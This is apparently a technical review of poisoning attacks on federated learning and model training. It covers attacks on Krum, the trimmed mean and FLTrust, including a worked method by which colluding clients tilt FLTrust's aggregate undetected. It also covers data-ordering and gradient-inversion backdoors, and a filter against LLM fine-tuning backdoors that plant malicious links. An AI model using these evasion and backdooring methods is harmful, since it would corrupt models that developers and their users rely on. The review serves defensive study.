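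On CIFAR-10, BAPerturb raised the error to 90% under the trimmed mean, 83.6% under the median and 84.6% under DnC. On MNIST, it raised the trimmed mean's error to 68.9%, while *A Little Is Enough*, Min-Max and Min-Sum all left it below 5%. Min-Max was stronger against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, where it raised the error to 90%, compared with 45.6% for BAPerturb. Two newer defences, FLAME and RoseAgg, kept the error below 20% on CIFAR-10 and below 2% on MNIST.

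Zhao and colleagues argue that most older attacks fail when the server rarely draws malicious clients. This fits their MNIST results but not those on CIFAR-10, where *A Little Is Enough* still produced errors of 73% under the trimmed mean and 83% under Multi-Krum. A more serious problem is that they report only that the attackers control fewer than half of the clients, so readers cannot tell how many the attack needs.

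### How many clients could an attacker control?

Baruch and colleagues corrupted up to 24% of the workers in their main tests, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr usually corrupted 20% of the clients, and McGaughey and colleagues corrupted 10%. Shejwalkar and his co-authors later argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022) that realistic shares of malicious clients are far smaller than those in these experiments.

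The objection is strong for a service that trains on people's phones. With a million phones, an attacker would have to take over 200,000 of them to reach 20%. If instead one phone in 1,000 is malicious and the server draws 100 per round, about 90% of rounds would include no malicious phones. Most of the others would include just one, which could move the median by only about 0.01σ. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had already seen a milder form of this effect in 2021. When the server drew ten of the 50 clients per round instead of using them all, the damage on CIFAR-10 fell by 31.8 points under the trimmed mean.

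Krum benefits less, with the damage falling by only 9.5 points in the same comparison. When all clients took part, a tailored attack by 5% of them left a CIFAR-10 model trained with Krum no more accurate than random guessing. Because Krum adopts a single client's update, one malicious client determines the result of the whole round whenever Krum selects it.

The objection is also weaker when a few organisations train a model together. If ten hospitals do so and an attacker compromises one, the malicious share is 10% and the attacker takes part in every round, as in the CHAMP experiments. In large networks, the share depends on how easily someone can enrol. Zhao and colleagues let their attacker add fake clients, and a service that lets anyone join without an identity check could have many more malicious participants than hacked phones.

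## Comparing updates with a trusted reference: FLTrust

Krum, the median and the trimmed mean compare client updates only with one another, so malicious clients help form the reference. In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) attribute the failures of such rules to the server having nothing it can trust. They give the server a small trusted dataset, called the root dataset, and the server trains on it in every round as if it were another client.

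The root dataset can be as small as 100 examples. A company could ask its staff to produce them, as Google did when it had employees type on its Gboard keyboard to supply data for next-word prediction. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail if the root dataset contains poisoned examples, for instance ones added by an insider.

### Scoring, rescaling and averaging

Let u₀ be the server's update and uᵢ the update from client i. In each round, the server:

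1. gives each client a trust score, which is the cosine similarity between the two updates, with negative values set to zero:

   Tᵢ = max(0, cos(uᵢ, u₀))

2. rescales each client's update to the length of its own:

   vᵢ = (‖u₀‖ / ‖uᵢ‖) · uᵢ

3. averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their scores:

   u = (T₁v₁ + … + Tₙvₙ) / (T₁ + … + Tₙ)

4. adds ηu to the model's parameters, where η is the learning rate.

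The second step shortens long updates and also lengthens short ones. Cao and colleagues expect short updates to come mostly from honest clients, so lengthening them should reduce the influence of malicious ones. FLTrust doesn't require a known number of malicious clients or an honest majority.

The researchers removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, using the MNIST digits with 20% of the clients malicious. The complete method had an error rate of 5% without an attack and at most 6% under any attack they tried. When they kept negative scores, the error rose to 28% without an attack and to at least 90% under every attack. When they left out the rescaling, an attacker could raise the error to 94% by multiplying the malicious updates by 100. Training on the root dataset alone gave an error of 21%, so the untrusted clients' updates still improve the model a lot.

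### A theorem that does not establish convergence

Cao and colleagues present a theorem that limits how far the trained model can end up from the best possible one, θ*, for any number of malicious clients. It assumes that:

- the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction and has a single minimum;
- the gradient of the loss changes at a rate of at most L;
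- gradients computed on random samples rarely stray far from their average;
- the root dataset and every client's data are independent samples from the same distribution;
- each client takes one gradient step per round.

The loss of a deep network is not convex, and clients in federated learning usually hold different kinds of data, so the theorem does not cover most of the paper's own experiments. After t rounds, the bound is

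‖θₜ − θ*‖ ≤ (1 − ρ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ + 12ηΔ₁/ρ

with 1 − ρ = √(1 − μ²/(4L²)) + 24ηΔ₂ + 2ηL

Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ are sampling errors that shrink as the root dataset grows. The bound is useful only if 1 − ρ is below 1, so that the distance to θ* shrinks each round. But the proof sets η to μ/(2L²), which makes the last term μ/L, and the square root and the last term then add up to more than 1 for every possible value of μ/L. If μ/L is 0.1, for example, they add up to about 1.1, so the bound grows by about 10% per round even with unlimited root data. Reworking the proof with a smaller learning rate doesn't help.

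The problem comes from a step in the proof that allows the aggregate to differ from the true gradient by up to twice that gradient's length, even if the server's gradient is perfect. An aggregate pointing in the opposite direction to the true gradient would meet this condition, so the case for FLTrust depends on experiments.

### The attack designed for FLTrust

The main experiments used six datasets, with a fifth of the clients malicious and 100 examples in the root dataset. For the adaptive attack, Cao and colleagues assumed an attacker who sees every honest update and the server's update too. If u is the aggregate without an attack, u′ the aggregate with one, and s the list of signs of u's entries, the attacker maximises

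s · (u − u′)

The attack pushes the parameters against the direction honest training would move them. The attacker starts from an older attack on the trimmed mean, described in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. The attacker then tries small random changes to each malicious update and moves the update along or against each change, depending on how the change affects the objective.

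The table compares error rates on test data. The trimmed mean is tested against the older attack, which was designed to target it, and FLTrust is tested against the adaptive attack.

| Dataset | Plain average, no attack | Trimmed mean, attacked | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clients with similar data | 4% | 13% | 4% | 4% |
| MNIST, clients with different data | 4% | 23% | 5% | 6% |
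| Clothing | 10% | 24% | 11% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16% | 72% | 18% | 20% |
| Movements recorded by phones | 3% | 36% | 4% | 5% |
| Images of tissue samples | 10% | 55% | 10% | 13% |

FLTrust also stopped a backdoor attack that scales up malicious updates. The backdoor worked at most 3% of the time on any dataset, compared with 96% on CIFAR-10 when the server aggregated updates with the trimmed mean or the median.

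FLTrust could even tolerate a malicious majority on some datasets. Under the adaptive attack, its error stayed close to that of plain averaging without an attack when up to 60% of the clients were malicious on CIFAR-10 and the clothing images. On the phone recordings, this held up to 40%. For MNIST with different data on each client, the paper gives the tolerable share as 90% in one place and "over 40%" in another. The median can't withstand a malicious majority, because the attackers can then choose the middle value.

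These results depend on how strong the adaptive attack was, and there are signs that it was weak. On all six datasets, the adaptive attack and the older attack it started from gave FLTrust the same error to the nearest percentage point. The search tried only 100 random changes for each malicious update, while even the small MNIST network has more than 100,000 parameters. In a later test with MNIST and a biased root dataset, the adaptive attack raised the error to only 12%, while an attack designed against Krum raised it to 89%. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

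### How far accepted updates can turn the model

FLTrust's score measures the angle between an update and the reference, but many different updates have the same angle. Let r be a vector of length 1 in the direction of the server's update. Any update of length 1 whose cosine with r is c has the form

v = c · r + √(1 − c²) · s

where s also has length 1 and is at a right angle to r. The score depends only on c, so the attacker can choose any sideways direction s. In a network with a million parameters, there are 999,999 independent directions to choose from. Even an update with a high cosine of 0.9 has a sideways part of length 0.44.

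Suppose that 80 honest clients each have a cosine of 0.5 with the server's update, and that their sideways parts point in different directions and cancel. Another 20 clients collude. Each has a cosine of 0.7 and a sideways part of length 0.71, and they all use the same sideways direction. Before FLTrust divides by the total score, the weighted sum contains

along the reference: 80 · 0.5 · 0.5 + 20 · 0.7 · 0.7 = 29.8

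sideways: 20 · 0.7 · 0.71 ≈ 10.0

The aggregate is therefore tilted about 18.5 degrees away from the reference, in a direction the attacker chose. Every malicious client scores higher than every honest one, so no score threshold could remove the attackers and keep the honest clients. The malicious clients are 20% of the total but have 26% of the weight.

An attack like this need not slow ordinary training. The total score is 54, so the aggregate moves the model 29.8/54, or 0.55, along the reference, compared with 0.50 if all the clients were honest. The error on ordinary test data might not rise. But if the sideways part of the update trains a backdoor into the model, its effect accumulates from round to round unless honest training counteracts it. Low error rates under attacks on overall accuracy are therefore weak evidence that FLTrust can stop a targeted attack.

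The tilt becomes much larger when the honest clients' updates are less aligned with the server's update. If their cosine with it is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the sum along the reference falls to 10.6, while the sideways part stays at 10.0. The aggregate then tilts by 43 degrees, and the malicious clients have 64% of the weight.

A group of malicious clients can get such a high score without seeing the server's update, because they can estimate it by training honestly and averaging the results. If the server's update and the honest updates each consist of a shared part and independent noise, and any two of them have a cosine of 0.5, the average of 20 honest updates has a cosine of about 0.69 with the server's. The attacker could turn this average by 45 degrees towards a harmful direction and still score about 0.49, almost the same as an honest client's 0.5.

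### When the root data is not representative

Cao and colleagues varied the size of the root dataset from 50 to 500 examples on MNIST. They found that 100 examples were enough to keep the error close to that of plain averaging without an attack, and adding more helped only slightly.

Bias in the root examples did much more damage. The researchers drew a growing share of the examples from a single class and spread the rest evenly over the other classes. Each cell in the table gives the error without an attack, followed by the error under the adaptive attack.

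| Dataset | No bias | 40% from one class | 60% from one class | 80% from one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clients with similar data | 4% / 4% | 4% / 8% | 5% / 12% | 5% / 90% |
| MNIST, clients with different data | 5% / 6% | 6% / 8% | 8% / 13% | 11% / 90% |
| Clothing | 11% / 14% | 12% / 16% | 15% / 90% | 16% / 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18% / 20% | 18% / 27% | 21% / 68% | 90% / 90% |
| Movements recorded by phones | 4% / 5% | 6% / 6% | 6% / 9% | 7% / 48% |
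| Images of tissue samples | 10% / 13% | 11% / 14% | 13% / 89% | 13% / 89% |

FLTrust tolerated moderate bias in the root data fairly well, though at 40% bias its performance dropped most on CIFAR-10. Above 40%, a developer could easily miss the danger because the model may still work well until someone attacks it. When 80% of the root data came from one class, the error on the first version of MNIST was 5% without an attack and 90% with one.

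The calculation with the tilted aggregate suggests why. If the server trains mostly on one kind of image, its update favors that kind, and honest clients with other data get lower scores. Some may have a negative cosine and receive no weight. An attacker who knows the server's update can still score well and so gains a larger share of the weight.

In practice, bias may also be harder to recognise than an excess of one class. Employees who type on a company's keyboard may write in fewer languages and about different subjects than its customers. A client whose user writes in an uncommon dialect could get a low score for honest data, and the developer would need test data in that dialect to notice the loss.

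### Faker and the difference between models and updates

Wang, Hu and Zou (2023), in *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?*, designed an attack called Faker to exploit similarity scores directly. The malicious client trains honestly and obtains a model with parameters w₁ to w_J. It then multiplies each parameter wⱼ by a positive factor aⱼ. Against FLTrust, it chooses the factors to maximise

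(Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²wⱼ²) · Σⱼ aⱼ

The fraction represents similarity to the honest model, and the sum of the factors roughly measures how much the attack changes that model. Since all the factors are positive, the poisoned model always has a positive cosine with the honest one. To save time, Wang and colleagues used only two different factors, one for a single layer and one for all the others. They set one at random and calculated the other with a formula, which took at most 0.03 seconds.

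The experiments with Faker used 100 clients, each with images from five of the ten classes. The table shows the error rates under FLTrust.

| Malicious clients | MNIST | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 17% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 19% | 58% |
| 5 | 41% | 21% | 67% |
| 10 | 90% | 55% | 78% |
| 20 | 90% | 60% | 85% |

A single malicious client did little harm, but ten made the MNIST model useless. FLTrust did far worse here than in the tests by Cao and colleagues, and Faker explains only part of the gap. Wang and colleagues also tested two older attacks adapted to FLTrust, and with 20 malicious clients these raised the CIFAR-10 error above 80%. Cao and colleagues had reported an error of only 20% on the same dataset under their adaptive attack. The two studies used different networks and divided the data among clients differently, which may account for some of this.

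FLTrust compares updates, but Wang and colleagues write their formulas for whole models and describe the defences in their experiments as evaluating local models. All clients start a round from the same model, so their finished models are almost parallel even when their updates are not. Suppose the shared model has length 10 and two clients change it by 0.1 in exactly opposite directions, both at a right angle to the model. The cosine similarity between their updates is −1, but between their models it is 0.9998. If the experiments compared whole models, they tested a much weaker defence than FLTrust.

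The argument that Faker always passes also fails for updates. Multiplying the model's parameters adds a change of (aⱼ − 1)wⱼ to each one, and the resulting update need not have a positive cosine with the server's. The attacker could instead apply the factors to the honest update, which would keep its cosine with the original positive. But every parameter would still move in the same direction as in honest training, so the attack would probably do much less harm.

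As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose that the server compare only a random half of the parameters, which it selects after all the clients have submitted their models. In their tests, this brought FLTrust's error with 20 malicious clients back to 10% on MNIST, 18% on clothing and 55% on CIFAR-10. The random choice does not obviously explain so large an improvement, because positive factors give a positive cosine on any subset of the parameters, and half of a very large number of parameters usually gives nearly the same cosine as all of them. The improvement may come instead from the server discarding suspicious models outright.

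### Backdoors that barely change the angle

In *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023) tested FLTrust against backdoors. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 50 rounds without an attack, then let 9 of the 20 clients submit backdoored models. The server had a root dataset of 100 representative images. The table shows how often the backdoor worked after the malicious round. MESAS is the researchers' own defence.

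| Attack | Plain average | FLTrust | MESAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in 10% of the malicious clients' images | 42.9% | 23.1% | 1.9% |
| Trigger in 30% of the images | 62.0% | 49.7% | 2.0% |
| Trigger in 10%, updates trained to have a normal length | 83.7% | 74.7% | 1.9% |
| Trigger in 30%, updates rescaled, each client's data mostly from one class | 63.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Trigger in 10%, clients with random classes in random amounts | 77.4% | 81.6% | 2.4% |

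Krauß and Dmitrienko count a backdoor as successful if it works more than 60% of the time. By that standard, FLTrust stopped most of the attacks they tried, but a backdoor that works half the time could still be very useful to an attacker. In the hardest case, where some clients had no images of certain classes, FLTrust did worse than plain averaging. The backdoor worked slightly more often, and accuracy on ordinary images was 26.8%, compared with 38.7% for plain averaging.

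They attribute the failures to backdoors that don't show up in the cosine or the length of the whole update. For example, an attacker might reverse the sign of one layer in an update that otherwise matches the server's exactly. If that layer accounts for 1% of the update's squared length, the cosine falls only from 1 to 0.98. A root dataset of ordinary images also contains no triggers, so the server's update, unlike a reference built from examples of unsafe behaviour, gives little indication of whether a backdoor is harmful.

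FLTrust's scores were also very low for all clients, including honest ones, mostly between 0.001 and 0.03. Krauß and Dmitrienko argue that this slows training, but FLTrust divides by the total of the scores, so low scores alone don't make the aggregate shorter. The more serious problem is that honest updates were almost at a right angle to the server's. A malicious client that reached a cosine of only 0.3 would have as much weight as ten honest clients with scores of 0.03.

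One of their adaptive attacks came close to this situation. The malicious clients first trained an honest model, then kept the last layer of their backdoored update close to the honest one, because that layer had caused most of the suspicious cosine values. FLTrust scored the malicious updates higher than the honest ones and gave seven of the eleven honest clients a score of zero. The backdoor remained weak in this test, so the attackers gained influence over the model but gave up much of the harm they intended.

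MESAS is meant to make this kind of concealment harder by checking six quantities, both for the whole model and for each layer. These are cosine, distance, the variance of the changes, the largest and smallest change to any parameter, and the number of parameters that increased. If the values are unevenly distributed around the median client, MESAS splits them into two groups, removes the smaller group and repeats the test. Krauß and Dmitrienko managed to disguise up to four of the six quantities together. They could sometimes disguise the variance as well, but this greatly reduced accuracy, and they never managed to disguise the number of increased parameters. However, MESAS uses the median client as its reference, so it needs an honest majority, which FLTrust was designed to do without.

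## Harmful gradients assembled from ordinary data

The attacks on Krum and FLTrust rely on malicious clients that can send any list of numbers. A developer can prevent this by computing every gradient from actual examples, but an attacker can still choose a harmful gradient first and then look for data that produces it. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) did this by choosing only the order and grouping of unaltered, correctly labelled training examples. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructed new images whose gradients approximate a malicious update.

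### Why the order of the data matters

Stochastic gradient descent, the training procedure described at the start, assumes that each batch is a random sample of the data. A single batch's gradient can be far from the gradient of the whole dataset, but the two agree on average. For one epoch of N batches, Shumailov and colleagues give the result, in slightly simplified notation, as

θ_end = θ − η Σⱼ gⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σ over k < j of Hⱼ gₖ + further terms

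Here gⱼ is the gradient of batch j at the starting parameters θ, and Hⱼ is the matrix of second derivatives of the batch's loss, which describes how that gradient changes as the parameters move. Only the second sum depends on the order of the batches, because it pairs each batch with the ones before it.

A model with one parameter can show how the order of batches affects training. Suppose batch A has the loss (θ − 1)²/2, which pulls θ towards 1, and batch B has the loss (θ + 1)²/2, which pulls it towards −1. Starting from 0 with a learning rate of 0.5, training on A and then B ends at −0.25, while B and then A ends at 0.25. The later batch has more influence because the earlier one has already moved θ away from the later batch's minimum. Under random shuffling, θ would average 0. An attacker who always puts A first can make θ settle at −1/3 after each pair, although both batches are legitimate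 and training uses them equally often.

### Lowering accuracy by sorting the data

The attacker must run code somewhere between the stored data and the training step, but needs no access to the model or advance knowledge of the dataset. Shumailov and colleagues suggest running it in the operating system, the disk, the storage manager or the software that draws random samples. During the first epoch, this code passes the data on normally while recording it and training a small substitute network. After that, it ranks the examples by the substitute's loss and delivers them in a new order, such as lowest to highest loss, highest to lowest, or alternating between the two ends. Ranking by gradient size would be more direct but take more computation, and examples with a high loss usually have large gradients.

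In the mildest version, the attacker changes only the order of whole batches. In a stronger version, the attacker also moves examples between batches, though training still uses each one once per epoch. The table gives the range of test accuracies over four ways of sorting. The attacked models were a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and a small text classifier on AG News, a set of news articles.

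| Data | Normal training | Whole batches reordered | Examples regrouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| News articles | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

Regrouping does more damage than reordering because randomly filled batches resemble one another, so their order has a limited effect. Batches sorted by loss differ much more. The figures in the last column understate the harm because they come from each model's best epoch, which was the first, when the attacker was still collecting data. In almost all later epochs, the image models did little better than random guessing.

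A developer would notice such a collapse, but a brief attack is harder to recognise. Shumailov and colleagues changed the data order only in the tenth epoch of a CIFAR-10 run and shuffled normally in the others. When every batch in that epoch contained images of a single class, the model had not fully recovered 90 epochs later. Sorting the data from low to high loss instead lowered accuracy at epoch 100 by about 3%, a drop that a developer could easily attribute to chance or poor settings.

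### A backdoor made of clean images

To plant a backdoor, the attacker prepares a batch of images with the trigger and the adversarial label but never trains the victim's model on it. The attacker computes this batch's gradient and searches the real training set for a batch X whose gradient is as close to it as possible:

choose X from the training set to minimise ‖∇L(triggered batch) − ∇L(X)‖²

The attacker runs a crude search, drawing 300 random batches and keeping the one whose gradient best matches the target gradient. The attacker then sends that batch to the model, mixed with up to 30% of other natural images so that normal learning continues. This resembles gradient matching, except that the attacker selects images instead of altering them. The match also only has to hold at the model's current parameters, because the attacker can search again before the next batch.

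Shumailov and colleagues tested the attack on a VGG16 network that had already trained normally on CIFAR-10 for 10 epochs. One trigger was a flag-like pattern over the whole image, and the other was nine white lines in its upper part. The table shows how often images with the trigger received the attacker's label at different batch sizes.

| Trigger | Network used for the search | 32 images | 64 images | 128 images |
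|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | The victim's own | 91.0% | 77.1% | 69.5% |
| Flag | A substitute | 56.3% | 48.8% | 68.1% |
| White lines | The victim's own | 33.9% | 25.0% | 21.8% |
| White lines | A substitute | 17.6% | 16.6% | 16.2% |

Without an attack, the rate was about 10%, or chance level. Training on images that really had the trigger and the wrong label raised it above 99%. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 78% and 84% under the ordering attacks, about the same as without them.

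An attacker who could compute gradients on the victim's model did better with small batches. Averages over 32 images vary about twice as much as averages over 128, so a random search is more likely to find an unusual gradient among the smaller batches. This pattern disappeared when the attacker used a substitute network. The results for the flag varied by around 20 percentage points between target classes, so the 68.1% for the largest batches may be partly due to luck.

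The choice of trigger mattered more than the batch size. Shumailov and colleagues think the attack mainly controls which mistake the model makes on inputs far from its training data. A pattern across the whole image produces such inputs, and it fooled the model much more often than the white lines did. The attack is therefore weaker than ordinary backdoor poisoning in most of these tests, and the successful trigger is easy to see. A few chosen batches could also change the model's answer for one image without a trigger.

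Norm and direction tests on single examples cannot detect this attack, because each example is a normal image with its correct label. EPIC would at most delete some natural outliers. Testing whole batches would also be difficult. If the attacker takes the best of 300 random batches, an equally good match should occur by chance about five times in each normal epoch with batches of 32. The attack differs from normal training in that many such batches arrive close together and all favour the same backdoor.

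### Who controls the shuffling

The remedy is to stop the attacker from controlling the order of the training examples. Training code can draw a random order from a seed that the data pipeline cannot influence, and check that it receives the examples in that order. The check is necessary because a compromised disk could return one image when the code asks for another. Comparing each file against a list of cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the files, would reveal the substitution. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness in their batches came from, though they did not test a defence.

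Controlled shuffling does not protect outsiders if the developer is the attacker. Light Blue Touchpaper, a security blog, gives the example of a company that wants a secretly sexist credit-scoring model. The company assembles a dataset that represents the whole population but starts training on ten rich men and ten poor women. An auditor who inspected only the dataset would find nothing wrong.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes that an outside verifier set the starting parameters and data order using a seed computed partly from the dataset. Changing even one bit of one example produces an entirely different order, so the developer can't adjust the data to suit a planned sequence. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) also requires a seed that nobody can predict, to stop people from claiming rewards for training they did not do. Both schemes need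 a verifier to check a record of the training run, whereas a developer worried only about a compromised disk needs just a seed and a list of hashes.

### Turning malicious updates into images

An attacker who can contribute data but not control its order faces a harder problem, because the training set may contain nothing with the right gradient. But in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker can convert any gradient attack into data poisoning in certain federated systems with learning guarantees. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) explains that the attacker generates random inputs and labels them as the desired model would. A system that reliably learns from its data will then end up near that model. Bouaziz and colleagues regard this equivalence as established only for convex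 losses, which have no suboptimal local minima where training can get stuck, and they set out to test it on neural networks.

The method borrows from privacy research, where gradient inversion reconstructs private training images from their gradients. A solution certainly exists in that setting because the gradients came from real images, but a malicious gradient may not match any image. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable values, far fewer than the parameters of a typical network, so most vectors are not the gradient of any image.

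At every training step, the attacker:

1. computes gradients on their own clean data, which comes from the same source as the victim's;
2. uses them to choose a malicious gradient;
3. adjusts the pixels of a set of images until their average gradient is as close to it as possible, keeping every pixel value within the valid range;
4. adds these images to the victim's next batch.

The attacker knows the model's current parameters and the aggregation rule but does not see the victim's batch. The images must have valid pixel values and labels, but they do not have to show anything recognizable, so a human reviewer could probably reject many of them.

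Bouaziz and colleagues inverted three kinds of gradient. Gradient ascent tries to make the average of the poisoned batch point against the clean average, so that training raises the loss. The orthogonal attack tries to put the two at a right angle, so that training stalls. The third attack adapts *A Little Is Enough* and minimises

‖g_p − (g_a − zσ)‖²

where g_p is the average gradient of the poisons, g_a the average gradient of the attacker's clean data, σ the standard deviation of each entry across that data, and z the number that changes the server's result most.

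### Results with and without Multi-Krum

When the attacker could submit gradients directly and the developer averaged them, all three attacks reduced a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to about 10% accuracy, even with 1% of each batch malicious. Poisoned images were less effective. At 1%, gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack slowed training slightly at most. For gradient ascent to reverse the average at that percentage, the poisons' mean gradient must point the opposite way and be more than 99 times as long as the clean mean. An attacker who submits gradients directly can choose such a vector, but there may be no image that produces it.

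The inverted version of *A Little Is Enough* did far more damage. With 1% poisons and plain averaging, training diverged in three of four runs. Bouaziz and colleagues describe this as the first data poisoning attack to reduce a neural network to chance level with a minority of poisons. An earlier attempt they cite needed at least 80% poisons and did less harm.

These poisons probably did not look benign, however. Under plain averaging, a larger z always shifts the result more, so the formula sets no limit on the shift and favors images with very long gradients. Clipping might have stopped these poisons, but the experiments did not include it.

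Multi-Krum discards gradients far from the others, so the attacker has to be more careful. Bouaziz and colleagues set it to tolerate 10% malicious contributions, which means it keeps slightly less than 90% of each batch. The table shows the share of poisoned images it accepted.

| Inverted attack | 1% poisons | 5% poisons | 10% poisons | 20% poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 91% |
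| Orthogonal | 0% | 0.03% | 18% | 85% |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 92% | 91% | 97% | 87% |

With 20% poisons, Multi-Krum's assumption no longer holds, and all three attacks get past it. Below that, Multi-Krum, which inspects gradients directly, accepted the poisons based on *A Little Is Enough* at least as often as it accepted the average example. Unlike the gradient-matched poisons of Geiping and colleagues, these images were designed to imitate benign gradients. With 5% poisons, they also drastically reduced the model's accuracy. But accepted poisons did not always cause damage, and Multi-Krum made the model more robust overall.

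### Where the inversion fails

The attack weakened models trained with Adam but did not destroy them. Most developers use this optimiser for vision transformers, a newer type of image network. With 20% poisons, the convolutional network's best validation accuracy fell from 67.1% to between 61.2% and 62.5%, and the network took 17 to 34 epochs to reach its best accuracy instead of four. A small vision transformer was also vulnerable, but less so, and only to larger shares of poison.

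Bouaziz and colleagues point out that Adam rescales the combined gradient, which prevents the abrupt divergence seen with plain gradient descent. Rescaling can't be the whole explanation, because malicious gradients submitted directly reduced the Adam-trained network's accuracy to 10% when they made up only 1% of contributions. The images probably didn't reproduce the malicious gradients closely enough.

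Tighter limits on the poison images weakened the attack further. It worked best when pixels could take any value, less well when the images had to be valid, and worst when each had to stay close to a real photograph. Stopping training early also limited the damage. A developer can therefore make the attack harder without examining gradients, by rejecting images that do not resemble real ones and keeping the best earlier version of the model.

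The attacker also needs the current parameters and a chance to insert new images at every step, whereas an ordinary data poisoner usually acts once. Bouaziz and colleagues call these conditions impractical for now. They are easier to meet in federated learning, where clients receive the shared model every round. A server could accept only updates that tamper-proof software on each client had computed from images. A malicious client could then no longer write its own update, but it could still feed the software images designed to produce a similar one. This restriction would stop some attacks but only weaken others, so the server would still need robust aggregation or another check on the updates. The experiments inverted one gradient at a time, and the update from a client that trains for several steps before reporting would be harder to control.

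## Filtering backdoors from language-model training data by gradient: GradSentry

Attackers can't adjust text in tiny steps as they can pixels, so it is harder to write a sentence with a chosen gradient than to make an image with one. Gradient filters may therefore work better on language models than on image models, and one has withstood an adaptive attack that its designers built. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for backdoors in fine-tuning data, which developers use to adapt an existing model to a new task. The filter runs once, before fine-tuning starts, and discards samples whose gradients have an unusual internal structure.

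*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier filter. It computes each sample's gradient at the model's output layer, compresses it to 32 numbers, sorts the samples into two clusters and discards the smaller one. The filter fails when most samples are poisoned, and it removes data even when none are. Zhao and colleagues found that it kept only 52.5% of a clean copy of WebQA, a set of questions and answers.

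GradSentry instead scores each sample individually. A poison can't escape removal because another sample has a similar gradient, as it might against EPIC, and the defender doesn't have to write examples of safe or unsafe behaviour for comparison.

### Measuring how evenly a gradient is spread

A language model produces its answer one token at a time. For each token, the output layer turns an internal representation h into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The last-layer formula from feature collision therefore applies once per token, and the gradient for a whole sample is the sum

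G = Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ

where pₜ and eₜ are, as before, the predicted probabilities and the label vector, now for the token at position t. To save time, GradSentry uses only the first eighth of this matrix's rows and the first eighth of its columns.

A singular value decomposition then rewrites the matrix as a sum of simpler ones:

G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors u₁, u₂ and so on have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, as are v₁, v₂ and so on. Each singular value σⱼ measures the strength of one component. GradSentry takes the 16 largest, divides each by their total to get shares s₁ to s₁₆, and computes the spectral entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

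H = −(s₁ log s₁ + … + s₁₆ log s₁₆) / log 16

If one component has all the strength, H is 0. Two equal components give 0.25, eight give 0.75 and sixteen give 1. Multiplying the gradient by a constant leaves each component's share unchanged, so an attacker can't lower the score by shortening the gradient. Rotating the gradient doesn't lower the score either.

To set the threshold, GradSentry fits a smooth curve to the distribution of all the samples' scores. With poisoned data, the curve usually has one peak for clean samples and another, at higher scores, for poisons. GradSentry sets the threshold at the lowest point between the two peaks and discards every sample that scores above it. If the curve has no clear valley, the threshold is 0.7.

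### Two lessons in one sample, or just a longer answer

The standard poisoned sample in these experiments has a trigger in the question and a correct answer followed by an invitation to click a malicious link. Zhao and colleagues argue that training on such a sample has to both preserve the model's ability to answer questions and connect the trigger to the link. They expect this to spread the gradient over more directions than a clean sample would, because a clean sample mostly strengthens patterns the model already has.

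Poisons could score higher simply because their answers are longer, a simpler explanation that the experiments don't rule out. In the formula for G, each token adds one component to the sum, so a sample with T trained tokens has at most T non-zero singular values, and its score can't exceed log T / log 16. If the loss counts only the answer's tokens, as is common in fine-tuning, a one-token answer always scores 0, however harmful it is. The invitation to click adds roughly a dozen tokens to what may otherwise be just a name.

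Both explanations fit the finding that the signal is strongest near the model's output. At the output layer, GradSentry separated clean samples from poisons almost perfectly. At many earlier layers, its automatic threshold was so low that it flagged nearly every sample.

### Results against ordinary backdoors

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on four question-and-answer datasets with 3,401 to 5,000 training samples each. They poisoned 10% of each dataset using four attacks, all with the same invitation to click. One inserted rare tokens into the question, one added a fixed sentence about a film, one placed trigger words in different parts of the input, and one rewrote the text in the style of the Bible.

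Without a defence, the backdoors worked between 50% and 99.5% of the time. GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of attack and dataset, and the backdoors' success rate fell to zero. The model's accuracy on clean questions was at most 1.7 percentage points lower than without the filter, and sometimes slightly higher.

Perfect recall, the share of poisons found, says nothing about how many clean samples the filter removes. Precision is the share of discarded samples that really are poisons, and the F1 score combines the two:

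F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

On three datasets, F1 was above 97%. On WebQA it was only 70–73%. Recall there was perfect, so precision was 54–58%. For every 340 poisoned samples, the filter also removed about 250 to 300 clean ones, or 8–10% of the clean data. Accuracy on WebQA hardly fell, but a developer with rare or expensive data might object to losing so many clean samples.

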